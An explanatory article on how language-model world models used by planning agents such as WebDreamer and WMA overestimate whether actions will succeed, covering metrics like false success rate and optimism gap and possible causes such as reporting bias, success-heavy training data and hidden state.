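# Overestimated action success in language-model world models used for agent planning

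## How does an agent use a language model to predict what its actions will do?

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model (LLM) to carry out a task by issuing actions, such as clicking a link, typing into a form or opening a drawer in a simulated kitchen, and reading the results. Many of these agents are reactive, meaning that the model chooses the next action directly from the current page or room. Others first use a language model to predict what each possible action would do, then take the action with the best predicted result. A language model used this way is called a *world model* because it predicts the next state or observation from the current one and an action. A prediction that an action will succeed is a *false success* if the action then fails in the real environment. Such errors matter in planning because the agent chooses its actions based on these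 predictions.

Agents predict what their actions will do because trying them out can be slow and hard to undo. *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) makes this argument for websites. Tree-search agents try different options and go back when one works badly. They can do this in sandboxes, where software can reset the site and replay the earlier clicks, but on a live shop they can't reset the site or reverse a submitted order that way. Tree search also took about 786 seconds per task on a set of shopping tasks, compared with about 179 for WebDreamer, the agent that Gu and colleagues built to predict outcomes instead.

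### States, observations and preconditions

The *policy* is the model that proposes the agent's actions. A *candidate action* is one the agent is considering but has not yet taken. A *scorer* rates the predicted results; papers also call it a value function, a reward model or a judge. One language model can fill all these roles with different prompts.

The *state* is everything about the environment that affects what happens next. For a web shop, this includes the order database, the basket and the user's login. The *observation* is the part the agent receives, such as a screenshot or an accessibility tree (a stripped-down list of the elements on a page). *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) defines a language world model purely in terms of observations, as a text generator that predicts the next observation from the interaction history and the current action. A correct observation can still leave the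 state uncertain. In an example from *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026), deleting a file changes a computer's state but may print nothing informative. *Hidden state* consists of facts that determine an action's result but are missing from the model's input.

A *precondition* is a condition that must hold for an action to have its intended effect, and the *effect* is the change that follows. For slicing bread, a precondition is having a knife in hand, and the effect is sliced bread. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of world models that work in text, describes one line of work that predicts an action's preconditions and effects separately. Most web agents use the model to predict only the effects.

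Research on these agents repeatedly uses five test environments. Zhou, Xu and colleagues built *WebArena* (2023), which has working copies of a shop, a forum, a code-hosting site and a content manager, with 812 tasks. *VisualWebArena* (2024) covers web tasks that depend on images, and *OSWorld* (2024) has 369 tasks in real computer environments with arbitrary applications. Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues turned household chores, such as heating a potato and putting it on the countertop, into text games in *ALFWorld* (2020). Wang, Jansen and colleagues did something similar for elementary-school science in *ScienceWorld* (2022), where experiments take place in a fixed ten-room house, according to *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026).

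ALFWorld's designers wrote explicit rules in PDDL, a planning language that defines each action by its preconditions and effects, and the game prints "Nothing happens" when an action fails. WebArena's rules are also deterministic, but they are in each website's code, which the agent cannot read. Researchers can still inspect the outcome. If a task requires placing an order, for example, the evaluation program checks whether the site recorded one, regardless of what the last page showed.

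### The loop as WebDreamer runs it

WebDreamer can run on an off-the-shelf model, in the main experiments GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. At every step it applies one rule:

a_t = argmax score(sim(o_t, a)), over all candidate actions a

From the current observation o_t, the agent simulates each candidate, scores each simulation, and executes the candidate with the highest score.

The agent samples the policy several times to get candidate actions, then uses a second prompt to remove those that look irrelevant to the task. This prompt filters only for relevance, and it favors keeping actions because an indirect one may help later. The proposal prompt instructs the policy to issue only actions that are valid on the current page, but the published pseudocode has no step that checks whether they are.

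The world model receives a screenshot, any actions and changes already simulated, and the operation to simulate. It is prompted to predict which page elements will appear, disappear or change content after the operation. An error message counts as a new element, so the model can correctly predict a failure, but the prompt does not include a question about whether the operation would work. The model outputs a short description in ordinary language rather than a whole page.

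WebDreamer can also look further ahead by asking the model for a plausible next action on the imagined page and predicting the result of that action too. A sequence of predictions in which each builds on the one before is called a *rollout*. Gu and colleagues found that predicting a single step was most effective, and they did this in their main experiments.

The scoring prompt gives the scorer the user's goal, the past actions, the current page and the predicted changes. The score is 1.0 if the predicted state successfully completes the task, 0.5 if it does not but the simulated steps are "on the right track", and 0 otherwise. WebDreamer runs several simulations and scorings per candidate action and averages the scores. The 0.5 score is hard to avoid in a one-step planner because most correct steps do not finish a task, so nearly every candidate would score 0 without it. However, it can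 overrate an action that belongs to the right part of the task but accomplishes nothing.

In the same prompt, Gu and colleagues warn the scorer that the changes are only predictions, that they may not match the real website, and that some proposed actions may not be available there. They add that unreasonable changes probably mean failure. So they saw the danger and relied on the scorer to deal with it. But the scorer has only the page the world model had and the world model's description, with no evidence of what the site would really do. These instructions may well lead it to give a strange prediction a low score, but a false success is usually not strange, because order buttons do lead to confirmation pages.

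The agent executes only the selected action in the real browser. It then observes the actual page, discards the simulations and plans again. Control engineers call this procedure model predictive control. The loop ends when the policy issues a stop action, the agent reaches its step limit, or the agent has repeated one action more than three times.

### WMA: training a model to predict only what changes

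In *Web Agents with World Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2024) built a world-model-augmented (WMA) agent that runs nearly the same loop, using a world model that they trained for this purpose. To collect training data for WebArena, they had an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, attempt 870 synthetic tasks, and recorded about 14,000 transitions. Each transition consists of the instruction, the page, the action and the page that followed.

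A page's accessibility tree averages about 4,000 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes), and a click on a menu changes only a few of them, so a prediction of the full next page mostly repeats the current one. Chae and colleagues instead used a matching algorithm to compare the old and new pages and list the elements that the action updated, deleted or added. A language model rewrote each list as a plain description. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, to produce that description from the instruction, the current page and the action. Li and colleagues call this delta prediction and contrast it with full-state prediction, which suits text games with short observations.

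The approach works best for actions that change the page. When a click has no effect, there is no difference to describe, so the published algorithm passes along the entire new page. How well the trained model learns to predict "no change" is therefore a separate question from how well it describes the changes that do occur.

At run time, WMA samples 20 actions from the policy and keeps the three most frequent. The world model describes the expected result of each, and a value function rates each description between 0 and 1. Chae and colleagues trained the value function on demonstrations from Mind2Web, a collection of recorded web tasks. The target score for each step is its position in the task divided by the total number of steps, so the third step of a six-step task scores 0.5, and the formula has no term for a step that failed.

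Unlike WebDreamer's prompt, WMA's prediction prompt tells the world model to verify whether the action achieves its intended effect and, if it does not, to explain why. The prompt later requires the predicted state to begin with the words "The expected effect is that", so the model has to fit any doubt from its reasoning into a sentence that starts by announcing an effect. The paper's ablations (experiments that remove or swap one component at a time) vary the training, the form of the prediction and the value function, but not this wording, so whether it biases the predictions is unknown.

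Both agents completed more tasks than their reactive counterparts, and their design is still in use. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) uses the pair as its reference for prediction at decision time. In *How To Train Your World Model* (2026), the policy ranks several candidates in one call, the world model predicts an observation for each, and the agent executes the candidate with the best-scored prediction. The same frozen language model proposes the candidates and scores the predictions. This avoids the need for a second model, but a misconception about the website can then affect both the proposal and the score. If the world model fails to return a usable prediction for any candidate, the agent falls back on the policy's first choice, but this safeguard doesn't catch predictions that are fluent but wrong.

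Li and colleagues also describe agents that use the world model as a verifier. The policy first chooses an action, and the world model's prediction then determines whether the agent executes it. If the model wrongly predicts success, the agent executes an action it should have rejected. In WebDreamer and WMA, the same error moves a bad candidate up the ranking.

### An order without an address

Suppose an agent has to buy a kettle and have it delivered to the user's home. It has reached the checkout page, and the required address field is empty. The policy proposes two candidate actions, clicking "Place order" and typing the address. The world model predicts that the click will lead to a confirmation page with an order number. The real site would stay on the checkout page and return an error, because the click's precondition, a filled address field, is not met.

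Here is how the decision could go on WebDreamer's scale, with three simulations per candidate and invented scores:

| Candidate | Predicted results | Scores | Average | Real result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click "Place order" | confirmation, confirmation, error | 1.0, 1.0, 0 | 0.67 | error, no order |
| Type the address | filled field, three times | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | filled field |

The agent clicks "Place order", although one simulation in three got the outcome right.

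The most obvious error is that the world model predicted a page the site does not produce. The log of the failed order doesn't show whether the empty field was visible in the screenshot. If it was, the model had the information it needed and failed to use it. If the field was below the edge of the screen, the fact that it was empty was hidden state, and the model could only have guessed it, however well it read the screenshot.

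A wrong score can lead the agent to choose the wrong action even when most of the predictions are right. The scorer in the table gave the predicted error a zero, so the click wins only if more than half of its simulations show a confirmation. A more lenient scorer might give the error half credit for being on the right track, because the agent is on the checkout page, close to its goal. If p is the share of simulations that predict a confirmation, the click's average is then p + 0.5(1 − p), or 0.5 + 0.5p. That is higher than the 0.5 for typing the address if even one simulation, out of any number, falsely predicts a confirmation.

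The third source of overestimated success is the assumption that the action can be executed at all, which appears in neither the prediction nor the score. The function sim takes a page and an action and returns a description of changes. It has no separate output for "this action is not possible here". If the shop had greyed out the button until the form was complete, the agent could still have asked what happens after a click, and by asking, it would have assumed that the click does something. Longer rollouts make this worse. Gu and colleagues report that when WebDreamer looked two or three steps ahead, the model proposed follow-up actions that seemed relevant to the task but were not available on the page it had just predicted. Rollouts from different first actions then became hard to tell apart, since they all looked more or less correct.

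After the click, the agent observes the real page. If the error message is visible, the agent can take it into account when it plans again, and the false prediction of success has wasted one step. If the message is outside the screenshot, the agent sees much the same page as before, may well make the same prediction, and can keep clicking until it reaches the limit on repeated actions. Both outcomes are mild because the shop refused the order. If the shop had filled in the missing address with an old saved one, it would have accepted the order, and the agent could not have undone the click by replanning.

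## How can overestimated success be measured?

In the kettle example, the world model mispredicted the result of one click. To find out how often a model makes that mistake, researchers need a large set of actions, a prediction for each, and a record of what each action did. They also have to decide what to count, and some common choices can make a model that greatly overestimates success look good.

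### Error rates for single actions

Suppose each prediction is either "this will succeed" or "this will fail". The *false success rate* is the share of failing actions that the model predicts will succeed. The *false failure rate* is the share of succeeding actions that it predicts will fail. The two rates have different denominators, so a model can do well on one and badly on the other. The *precision* of predicted success is the share of predicted successes that actually succeed. It shows how far an agent can trust a prediction of success when deciding whether to act on it.

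In an invented example, 700 of 1,000 actions succeed, and the model has a false failure rate of 5% and a false success rate of 60%.

| | Really succeeds | Really fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted to succeed | 665 | 180 | 845 |
| Predicted to fail | 35 | 120 | 155 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

The model is right 785 times, an accuracy of 78.5%, and its precision is 665 out of 845, or 79%. Both figures look respectable even though the model misses three of every five failures. Predicting success for every action would give an accuracy of 70%, which is 8.5 points lower than the model's.

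Accuracy hides the problem because it weights each kind of error by how common the situation is. If s is the share of actions that succeed, then

accuracy = s × (1 − false failure rate) + (1 − s) × (1 − false success rate).

When s is close to 1, the second term almost vanishes, and with it nearly everything the model does on failing actions. With the two error rates held fixed, the other numbers change a lot with the mix of actions:

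| Share of actions that succeed | Accuracy | Accuracy of always predicting "success" | Precision of predicted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 92% | 95% | 97% |
| 70% | 78.5% | 70% | 79% |
| 30% | 56.5% | 30% | 40% |

This matters because test data usually come from the logs of a fairly competent agent, which mostly took actions that worked. A planner uses the world model to evaluate candidate actions, including ones that such an agent would have skipped. If more of those fail, precision measured on the log will be higher than precision during planning. The two error rates transfer better to planning, though not perfectly, since failures among the planner's candidates may also be harder to detect than those in the log.

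Even a long log gives a poor estimate of the false success rate if it also contains few failures. If 990 of 1,000 logged actions succeed and the model predicts success for 6 of the 10 failures, the estimate is 60%, but a 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 88%. Researchers can avoid this by collecting failures on purpose. In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this for a related problem, predicting what a machine-learning program will print when it runs. Only 40.7% of their 497,056 training programs ran cleanly. They kept the failed runs because a world model trained only on clean runs is least accurate on buggy programs, where accuracy matters most to the search.

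Ko and colleagues also score crashes separately. On held-out programs, their model predicted the right class of crash 76.4% of the time. It therefore predicted a clean run for at most 23.6% of crashes, since its errors also include crashes for which it predicted the wrong class of crash.

### When the prediction is a probability

Many world models can assign probabilities to their predictions. Such a model is *calibrated* if its probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the actions it gives an 80% chance of success do succeed. If the model is overoptimistic, only 60% of those actions might succeed.

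The model in *MLE-World* first predicts the type of error, including "no error", and the probability of its top choice is its confidence. Ko and colleagues sorted 1,700 held-out programs into five groups by confidence and found that accuracy rose with each more confident group. This makes the confidence useful for deciding which programs to actually run. Calibration is a stricter test because each confidence level must also match the accuracy at that level.

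Calibration alone isn't enough for planning either. In the invented example, a model that gave every action a 70% chance of success would be perfectly calibrated over the 1,000 actions but useless for choosing among them. A similar problem occurred in robot video models, which predict camera images instead of text. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) tested a training variant that labeled every perturbed replay a failure, including 580 that had succeeded. The model became less optimistic on its training data but also gave low values to actions that worked. On new data, the gap between its values for succeeding and failing actions was 0.103, compared with 0.282 for the paper's own method. A fall in average optimism is therefore worth reporting only alongside a measure of how well the model separates good actions from bad ones.

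### Exact match

The most common score for text world models is *exact match*, the share of predictions that reproduce the real next observation word for word. *From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest set of these scores, covering five environments: ALFWorld, ScienceWorld, TextWorld (which generates short text adventures), WebShop (a simulated online shop) and StableToolBench (where the model has to imitate the responses of software services).

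They compared seven commercial models, prompted with either no examples or three, with two small open models they trained for the job, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The training data were recordings of GPT-4o acting in the environments, including both successes and failures. They used 40,000 episodes for each of the three text games, 70,000 for WebShop, and 160,000 single calls for StableToolBench, which has no longer episodes. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched both the observation and a flag for whether the task was complete.

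| Exact match (%) | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | TextWorld | WebShop | StableToolBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, no examples (range) | 35–65 | 13–57 | 0–18 | 46–59 | 0 |
| Prompted, three examples (range) | 57–77 | 49–73 | 11–49 | 57–66 | 0 |
| Trained Qwen2.5-7B | 99.9 | 98.6 | 70.6 | 79.1 | 48.9 |
| Trained Llama-3.1-8B | 99.7 | 98.6 | 70.5 | 77.2 | 49.3 |

Training helps, but the prompted scores are hard to interpret as a measure of understanding. GPT-5 rose from 35% to 67% in ALFWorld after seeing three examples. It can't learn many household rules from three examples, so much of that gain probably came from learning the wording of the game's replies. Li and colleagues treat the TextWorld scores as a lower bound because the game can describe the same state in several ways.

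The larger limitation of exact match for measuring false success is that it pools every kind of mistake. A misquoted price counts the same as an imaginary order confirmation, and the published scores don't separate out the steps on which the action failed. When accuracy is very high, the scores still put an upper limit on the rate of false success. The Qwen model got 0.13% of ALFWorld steps wrong. If 5% of ALFWorld steps were failed actions, the model mispredicted at most 2.6% of the failures, even if every one of its errors was a false success. In WebShop, 21% of predictions were wrong, so with the same share of failed actions, every failure could have been predicted as a success.

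The published examples include two in which a trained model correctly predicted that an action would fail because a requirement was not met. In ALFWorld, the agent issues the command "Take pillow 1" without naming the bed the pillow is on, and the world model returns "Nothing happens". In ScienceWorld, the model predicts that the agent can't walk through a closed kitchen door. Two examples are too few to show how often the model predicts such failures correctly.

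StableToolBench can't be used to measure a model's false success rate on bad calls. Li and colleagues removed samples with errors before splitting the data, so neither the training set nor the test set contains failed calls. The prompt also includes instructions to leave the error field empty and return what the service is meant to return, even when the input is wrong.

### Replaying plans in the real environment

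Another approach is to let an agent complete a whole task inside the world model, then replay the same actions in the real environment. The *optimism gap* is the plans' success rate inside the world model minus their success rate on replay. This method doesn't require anyone to label single actions or compare wordings, because the real environment determines whether each plan worked.

The gap is a net figure, however. Suppose that b plans succeed only inside the model and c plans succeed only on replay, out of N. Then

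optimism gap = (b − c) / N.

The b plans are false successes and the c plans are false failures, and they cancel. A gap of zero may mean that the model is right about every plan, or that it errs equally often in both directions. (The same arithmetic applies to the invented example, where the model predicts 84.5% success against a real 70%, and the difference of 14.5 points is 180 false successes minus 35 false failures, per 1,000.)

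Li and colleagues ran seven agents in four environments and recorded three success rates for each: acting in the real environment from the start, acting inside the world model, and replaying the world-model actions for real. They summarize the results with a *consistency ratio*, which is the replay success rate divided by the real one. They do not report the optimism gap, but it follows from their columns by subtraction. These are averages over the seven agents, in percent:

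| World model | Environment | Real | Inside model | Replay | Consistency ratio | Optimism gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | ALFWorld | 61.5 | 58.2 | 59.2 | 0.96 | −1.0 |
| Qwen | ScienceWorld | 45.4 | 42.1 | 41.1 | 0.91 | +1.0 |
| Qwen | TextWorld | 99.5 | 99.9 | 91.6 | 0.92 | +8.3 |
| Qwen | WebShop | 30.2 | 21.8 | 20.1 | 0.67 | +1.7 |
| Llama | ALFWorld | 61.5 | 60.6 | 60.1 | 0.98 | +0.5 |
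| Llama | ScienceWorld | 45.4 | 46.5 | 40.5 | 0.89 | +5.9 |
| Llama | TextWorld | 99.5 | 96.7 | 87.6 | 0.88 | +9.1 |
| Llama | WebShop | 30.2 | 26.4 | 23.0 | 0.76 | +3.4 |

One entry differs from the published table. Li and colleagues report an average replay success of 30.52 for the Llama model in ScienceWorld, but the seven rows above it average 40.5, which also fits their consistency ratio of 0.89. Using 30.52 would inflate the gap from about 6 points to 16.

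The consistency ratio does not include success inside the world model, so it cannot show how much that success is overestimated. If an agent succeeds 60% of the time in reality and 54% on replay, the ratio is 0.9 whether its success inside the world model was 54% or 95%. GPT-4-turbo, shopping inside the Llama world model, succeeded 25.5% of the time there and 17.9% on replay, so about three in ten of its apparent successes were lost. Its consistency ratio is still a nearly perfect 1.01, because it succeeded only 17.7% of the time in the real shop. The choice of measure also changes which of the four environments looks least reliable, from WebShop under the ratio to TextWorld under the optimism gap.

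The survey by Li and colleagues wrongly describes the consistency ratio as the fraction of plans successful in the world model that also succeed in the real environment. That fraction would be the precision of predicted success for whole plans, which is more useful for measuring overestimated success than what the formula actually computes.

*Beyond State Consistency* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter version, the *pairwise* consistency ratio. It takes the tasks that an agent solves in the real environment and counts how many the agent still solves on replay. Gains on some tasks therefore can't offset losses on others, but it too ignores tasks that the agent solves only inside the world model.

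### Who is acting makes a difference

The averages hide large differences between agents. In TextWorld with the Qwen world model, GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 100% of its games inside the model and in 69% on replay. No game failed inside the model, so there were no false failures to offset the false successes, and the 31-point gap is exactly the share of games that were false successes. The false success rate was 100%, since the model had reported success for every plan that failed on replay. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 100% to 76%, while GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 100%.

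An average gap near zero can hide large errors in opposite directions. The Qwen world model's gap of +1.0 on ScienceWorld combines an overestimate for GPT-4-turbo's plans (50% predicted success, 37% actual) with an underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5's (46% predicted, 58% actual).

Li and colleagues attribute the trouble with weaker agents to the world models' training data, which came from GPT-4o and rarely included some of the actions weaker agents take. They tested this in ScienceWorld by training one model on 4,000 GPT-4o episodes and another on 1,000 episodes from each of four agents. For four other agents that had contributed no data to either model, the average consistency ratio improved from 0.83 to 0.91. However, these agents' success rate was about 7 points lower inside the GPT-4o-trained model than on replay, and about 10 points higher inside the mixed-data model than on replay.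 Replay success barely changed, from 33.3% to 33.7%, so the mixed data mainly raised success inside the model.

The effect of weak agents is larger still in the tests by Huang and colleagues, who ran other agents in the same trained TextWorld model. Qwen3-32B solved 97% of the real games and 100% of the simulated ones, but only 49% on replay. The most extreme results came from two much smaller agents. Qwen3-0.6B solved none of 200 real games but 85 simulated ones. Qwen3-1.7B solved 7 real games and 75 simulated ones, with only 6 in common, for a precision of 8%. Huang and colleagues describe the extra successes as plans that fail on replay, but the totals match the agents' separate runs in the real games. They therefore seem to be comparing two runs in which the agent may have acted differently, which is weaker evidence about any particular plan. The consistency ratio is also undefined for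 an agent that never succeeds in the real games, such as Qwen3-0.6B, because its denominator is zero.

*From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) also found overestimated success in Diplomacy, a board game in which several players form alliances and move simultaneously. Plans looked more successful in a language model's simulation than in the game engine when the model didn't know the other players' moves.

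### How far to trust a small gap

The near-zero gaps in ALFWorld are encouraging for these particular models, and they stayed within 2 points of zero when Li and colleagues changed the room layouts or introduced new room types. But at the start of every game, the ALFWorld model received the full initial state, including the contents of closed containers. A web agent's world model rarely gets this kind of information. In the published example, the model's input included the fact that cabinet 3 was closed and held a mug, while the agent saw only that there was a cabinet 3. The initial state therefore revealed many preconditions that would otherwise be hidden, such as whether an object is where the agent expects it.

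The ScienceWorld model received a similar room-by-room description and the list of subgoals that the game uses to track progress. (In the printed example, the kitchen and living room entries repeat the bathroom's description, so the information may have been incomplete.) The TextWorld model received no such description and had the largest gap. The environments differ in too many other ways to attribute this to hidden state alone, but a result from ALFWorld may not hold where the model has to guess hidden state, such as what is behind a closed door.

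WebShop's small optimism gap is weak evidence of accuracy for a different reason. When Huang and colleagues ran Qwen agents there, 82% to 97% of the episodes inside the world models reached the 50-step limit, while none did in the real shop. They attribute this partly to the world model's failure to reproduce the signal that a purchase is complete. If few simulated episodes finish, few can be counted as false successes, so the gap will be small for a reason largely unrelated to accuracy. When Li and colleagues started the simulation from real search results, the consistency ratio for GPT-4o rose from 56% to nearly 100%.

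Replay is also a harsher test than many planning agents face, because it carries out a fixed list of actions and gives the agent no chance to react when one fails. WebDreamer and WMA look at the real page after every step, so they could recover from some of the errors that ruin a replayed plan. For these agents, and for the check before purchase that Li and colleagues tried in WebShop, the false success rate on the single actions they consider is more relevant. That rate can't be worked out from the replay tables, because a failed plan doesn't show which of its predictions was wrong.

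## Why would the predictions lean towards success?

A world model can err in either direction, so a lean towards success needs an explanation. The four main candidates are the way people write about actions, training data in which most actions work, state that the model cannot observe, and the post-training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. The evidence is stronger for some than for others, and the most direct experiments used robot models.

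### Reporting bias

*Reporting bias* is a mismatch between how often things happen and how often people write about them. People rarely write down what a reader would assume. A recipe tells the cook to slice the bread without mentioning that this takes a knife, and hardly anyone writes about clicking a greyed-out button. Slicing almost always succeeds in text like this, so a language model can learn that the action produces its effect without learning the precondition.

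The size of the distortion depends on how much less often people report failures. If s is the share of attempts that succeed, and people write about a failure k times as often as about a success, then

share of successes in the text = s / (s + k(1 − s)).

If the real success rate is 70% and failures are written about a fifth as often as successes (k = 0.2), successes make up 92% of the written accounts. But k can also be greater than 1. Support forums are full of error messages because people whose orders went through have little reason to post. With k = 5 and the same 70% success rate, successes make up only 32% of the accounts. Reporting bias should therefore make predictions too optimistic where failures are dull and go unmentioned, and perhaps too pessimistic where failures are notorious.

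Researchers could test this explanation by picking actions that fail equally often in a real environment but differ in how often people write about the failure. For example, people write about declined payments more often than clicks on disabled buttons. If reporting bias contributes to the errors, the model should wrongly predict success more often for the disabled buttons. A more expensive test would train two small models on the same text, but with the missing failures and preconditions added back for one of them.

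The experiments on the other three causes don't include this comparison, so the effect of reporting bias on world models is still a hypothesis. Li and colleagues' comparison of prompted and trained models comes close, since a prompted model depends more on what it learned from general text. But it uses exact match, which doesn't measure how often a model predicts success for an action that fails.

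### Training data in which most actions succeed

World models that learn from recorded actions can have a similar problem, because most recordings come from skilled people or agents. The best evidence comes from two studies of robot video models, not language models. One of the models also predicts a score for how likely the task is to succeed. As with language models, the question is whether the predicted result gets worse when the action does.

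Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MiraBench*, suggest how a model could come to ignore a bad action. They split the probability of a predicted video into two factors:

p(video | scene, action) ∝ p_prior(video | scene) × p_residual(video | scene, action)

If nearly every recording of a gripper next to a cup ends with the gripper lifting the cup, the first factor strongly favors a successful grasp. Opening the gripper too early affects only the second factor, which may be too weak to change the predicted outcome.

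*World Models Dream of Success* includes a proof that training data can allow a model to ignore actions. Suppose each situation x appears in the data with only one action, π(x). Then for any predictor f(x, a) that uses the action, the predictor h(x) = f(x, π(x)) ignores it and fits the training data equally well. The data therefore don't force a model to learn what a different action would have done, even if many of the recorded actions failed, because no situation appears with more than one action. The proof shows only that this is possible, and the researchers don't claim that trained models ignore actions for this reason.

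They measured the behavior itself in Cosmos Policy, a released robot model. They altered successful demonstrations from LIBERO, a collection of simulated manipulation tasks, for example by weakening the grip or tilting the wrist. They then ran the altered actions in the simulator to see which failed. In the table, a predicted value above 0.5 counts as a prediction of success, although the researchers don't treat the values as calibrated probabilities. The last column shows the probability that the model assigns a higher value to a random successful action than to a random failed one, so 0.5 is chance level.

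| Task group | Failing actions valued above 0.5 | Succeeding actions valued above 0.5 | Chance of ranking a pair correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 79.1% | 69.5% | 0.497 |
| Spatial | 65.7% | 63.4% | 0.518 |
| Object | 54.6% | 42.6% | 0.464 |
| LIBERO-10 | 2.5% | 0.3% | 0.479 |

The model barely distinguished good actions from bad ones in any group. On the Goal tasks it appeared strongly optimistic, with a false success rate of 79%. On LIBERO-10 it rated nearly everything a failure, including 99.7% of the actions that worked. One possible reason is that its training values shrink with the number of steps left, so an action far from the end of a task can score low however good it is. The more general fault is therefore that the model's ratings depend too little on the action, which leads to optimism only where its default value is high.

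The model may also have recognized particular demonstrations. Most of the failing Goal actions were altered versions of demonstrations in its training data. Its false success rate was 26% on the 53 that were not, which implies a rate of about 86% on the other 431. A model that remembered how the original demonstrations ended would show this pattern. But these 53 failures come from only three demonstrations, and differences between tasks could also explain the gap.

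The researchers found similar errors in predicted video. They adapted a model called Ctrl-World to a real robot arm using only successful demonstrations, then gave it actions that had failed on the arm. For 65 of 71 failed attempts to pick up and place a cup, the predicted video was closer to a recorded success than to the recorded failure. In one example, the arm lets go of the cup, but the predicted video shows it still holding on. This distance measure somewhat overstates the problem. In a separate set of 15 failing actions, 13 predictions were successes by this measure, but a majority of three human raters judged only 8 to be successes.

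Yang and colleagues tested a wider range of models, 12 configurations in all, on actions designed to fail, such as releasing an object too soon. They used automated judges to decide whether the predicted video still showed success. The false success rate ranged from 13% to 87% and was above 50% for nine of the 12.

One of their comparisons is between the general version of DreamDojo, a robot video model, and a version trained further on mostly successful recordings of a humanoid robot. For the smaller model, the further training raised the completion of ordinary tasks from 14% to 92% and the false success rate from 51% to 77%. For the larger model, completion rose from 18% to 92%, but the false success rate stayed at 87%.

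The rise in the smaller model is weak evidence that successful data cause optimism. A model that rarely produces a recognizable completed task can rarely show a false success, so some of the rise may just reflect better video. Oddly, before the extra training, the larger model completed 18% of tasks when the action was right but was scored as showing success for 87% of the wrong ones. This is probably because the judges also count a prediction as a false success when it stays too close to the video for the unaltered action. If so, the score measures both optimism and insensitivity to changes in the action.

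Some of the designed failures might also succeed if executed. Yang and colleagues assume they would all fail, based on the physics of the task. *World Models Dream of Success* borrowed the six types of alteration and executed them in LIBERO, where only 47% failed even at the highest severity. The robots and tasks differ, so this figure doesn't apply directly to MiraBench, but some of its "false successes" may be correct predictions.

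To isolate the effect of success-heavy data, researchers would have to train the same model several times and vary only the share of failures. *World Models Dream of Success* has the nearest experiment, although it adds failures to a finished model instead of training one from the beginning. The released model's official data already included 300 failures among 2,000 recordings. The researchers tried three ways of adding more, and tested each on the same 484 failing Goal actions:

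| Added failures | False success rate | Mean value, failing actions | Mean value, succeeding actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (further training on the official data) | 79% | 0.59–0.60 | 0.60–0.61 |
| Repeats of the 300 existing failures | 78% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 140 new failures by the robot's own policy | 67% | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| 140 failures made by altering successful demonstrations | 47% | 0.46 | 0.59 |

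Repeating old failures had almost no effect. New failures by the policy made the model more likely to predict failure for every action, including the ones that worked. Only the altered demonstrations, which are the basis of the paper's repair method, CureWM, much improved the model's ability to distinguish actions that work from actions that fail. This fits the proof, since an altered demonstration shows a familiar situation with a different action and result. But the altered demonstrations had an advantage in the test, because the test failures came from the same six types of alteration.

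A low share of failures is therefore not a sufficient explanation, at least for this robot model. The equivalent experiment for language models would take fairly little compute. Researchers could train copies of one small model on ALFWorld recordings with different shares of failed steps, then compare their false success rates on new failed steps. Li and colleagues had suitable recordings, but they varied which agents supplied the episodes rather than the share of failed steps.

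### State that the model cannot see

In the kettle example, if the address field is below the edge of the screenshot, the checkout page looks the same whether the field is empty or filled, but the click places the order only if the field is filled. A world model given only the screenshot cannot predict both cases correctly, even with detailed knowledge of shops.

*The GUI Is Not the State* (2026) tests this situation on Android phones (a GUI, or graphical user interface, is what appears on the screen). Its benchmark has 800 pairs of real interactions. In each pair, the current screen and the next action are the same, but the results differ because of something that happened earlier. For example, the user confirms a file move in one history and cancels it in the other, then returns to the same empty search page in both. Searching for the file then finds it in only one history. Other pairs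 depend on the text in the clipboard, the order of songs in a queue, or the time left on a timer. The researchers checked that the complete input to each world model was identical within every pair.

They tested two models, Code2World-8B and gWorld-8B, which predict the next screen by writing code for it. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which a model predicted both results correctly, with Code2World first:

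| Added to the screen and action | Files | Clipboard | Song order | Timers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Full interaction history | 2 / 14 | 51 / 46 | 0 / 1.5 | 0 / 0 |
| The true hidden state | 85 / 93 | 100 / 98 | 84 / 84.5 | 95 / 100 |

The design almost guarantees the zeros in the first row, because identical inputs lead to the same prediction unless random sampling happens to vary it in the right way. The second row is more informative because the history contained the evidence the models needed, but they made little use of it outside the clipboard tasks. When a separate small model first inferred the hidden state from the history, the two world models got about 80% of pairs right.

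In the last row, where the scores are high, the added text described both the hidden state and what the action would lead to in that state. The scores show that the models could draw the right screen with this information, but not that they could have worked out the consequence from the state themselves.

Hidden state on its own causes errors in both directions. Suppose 70% of clicks on identical-looking checkout pages succeed. A model that predicts success at random 70% of the time will be wrong about many individual clicks but have no optimism gap. A model that always predicts the most likely result will predict success every time, so its false success rate is 100% and it overestimates success by 30 points, even though it has learned the correct odds. If most clicks failed, the same rule would make the model too pessimistic.

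The odds can also come from the wrong population. If a model learned its 70% from a competent agent's log, but only 40% of the clicks a planner considers would work, even random guesses at 70% overestimate success by 30 points. Success-heavy data and hidden state can therefore combine, with the data determining how the model fills the gap. (The other players' moves in Diplomacy are hidden state too, and that simulation erred towards success.)

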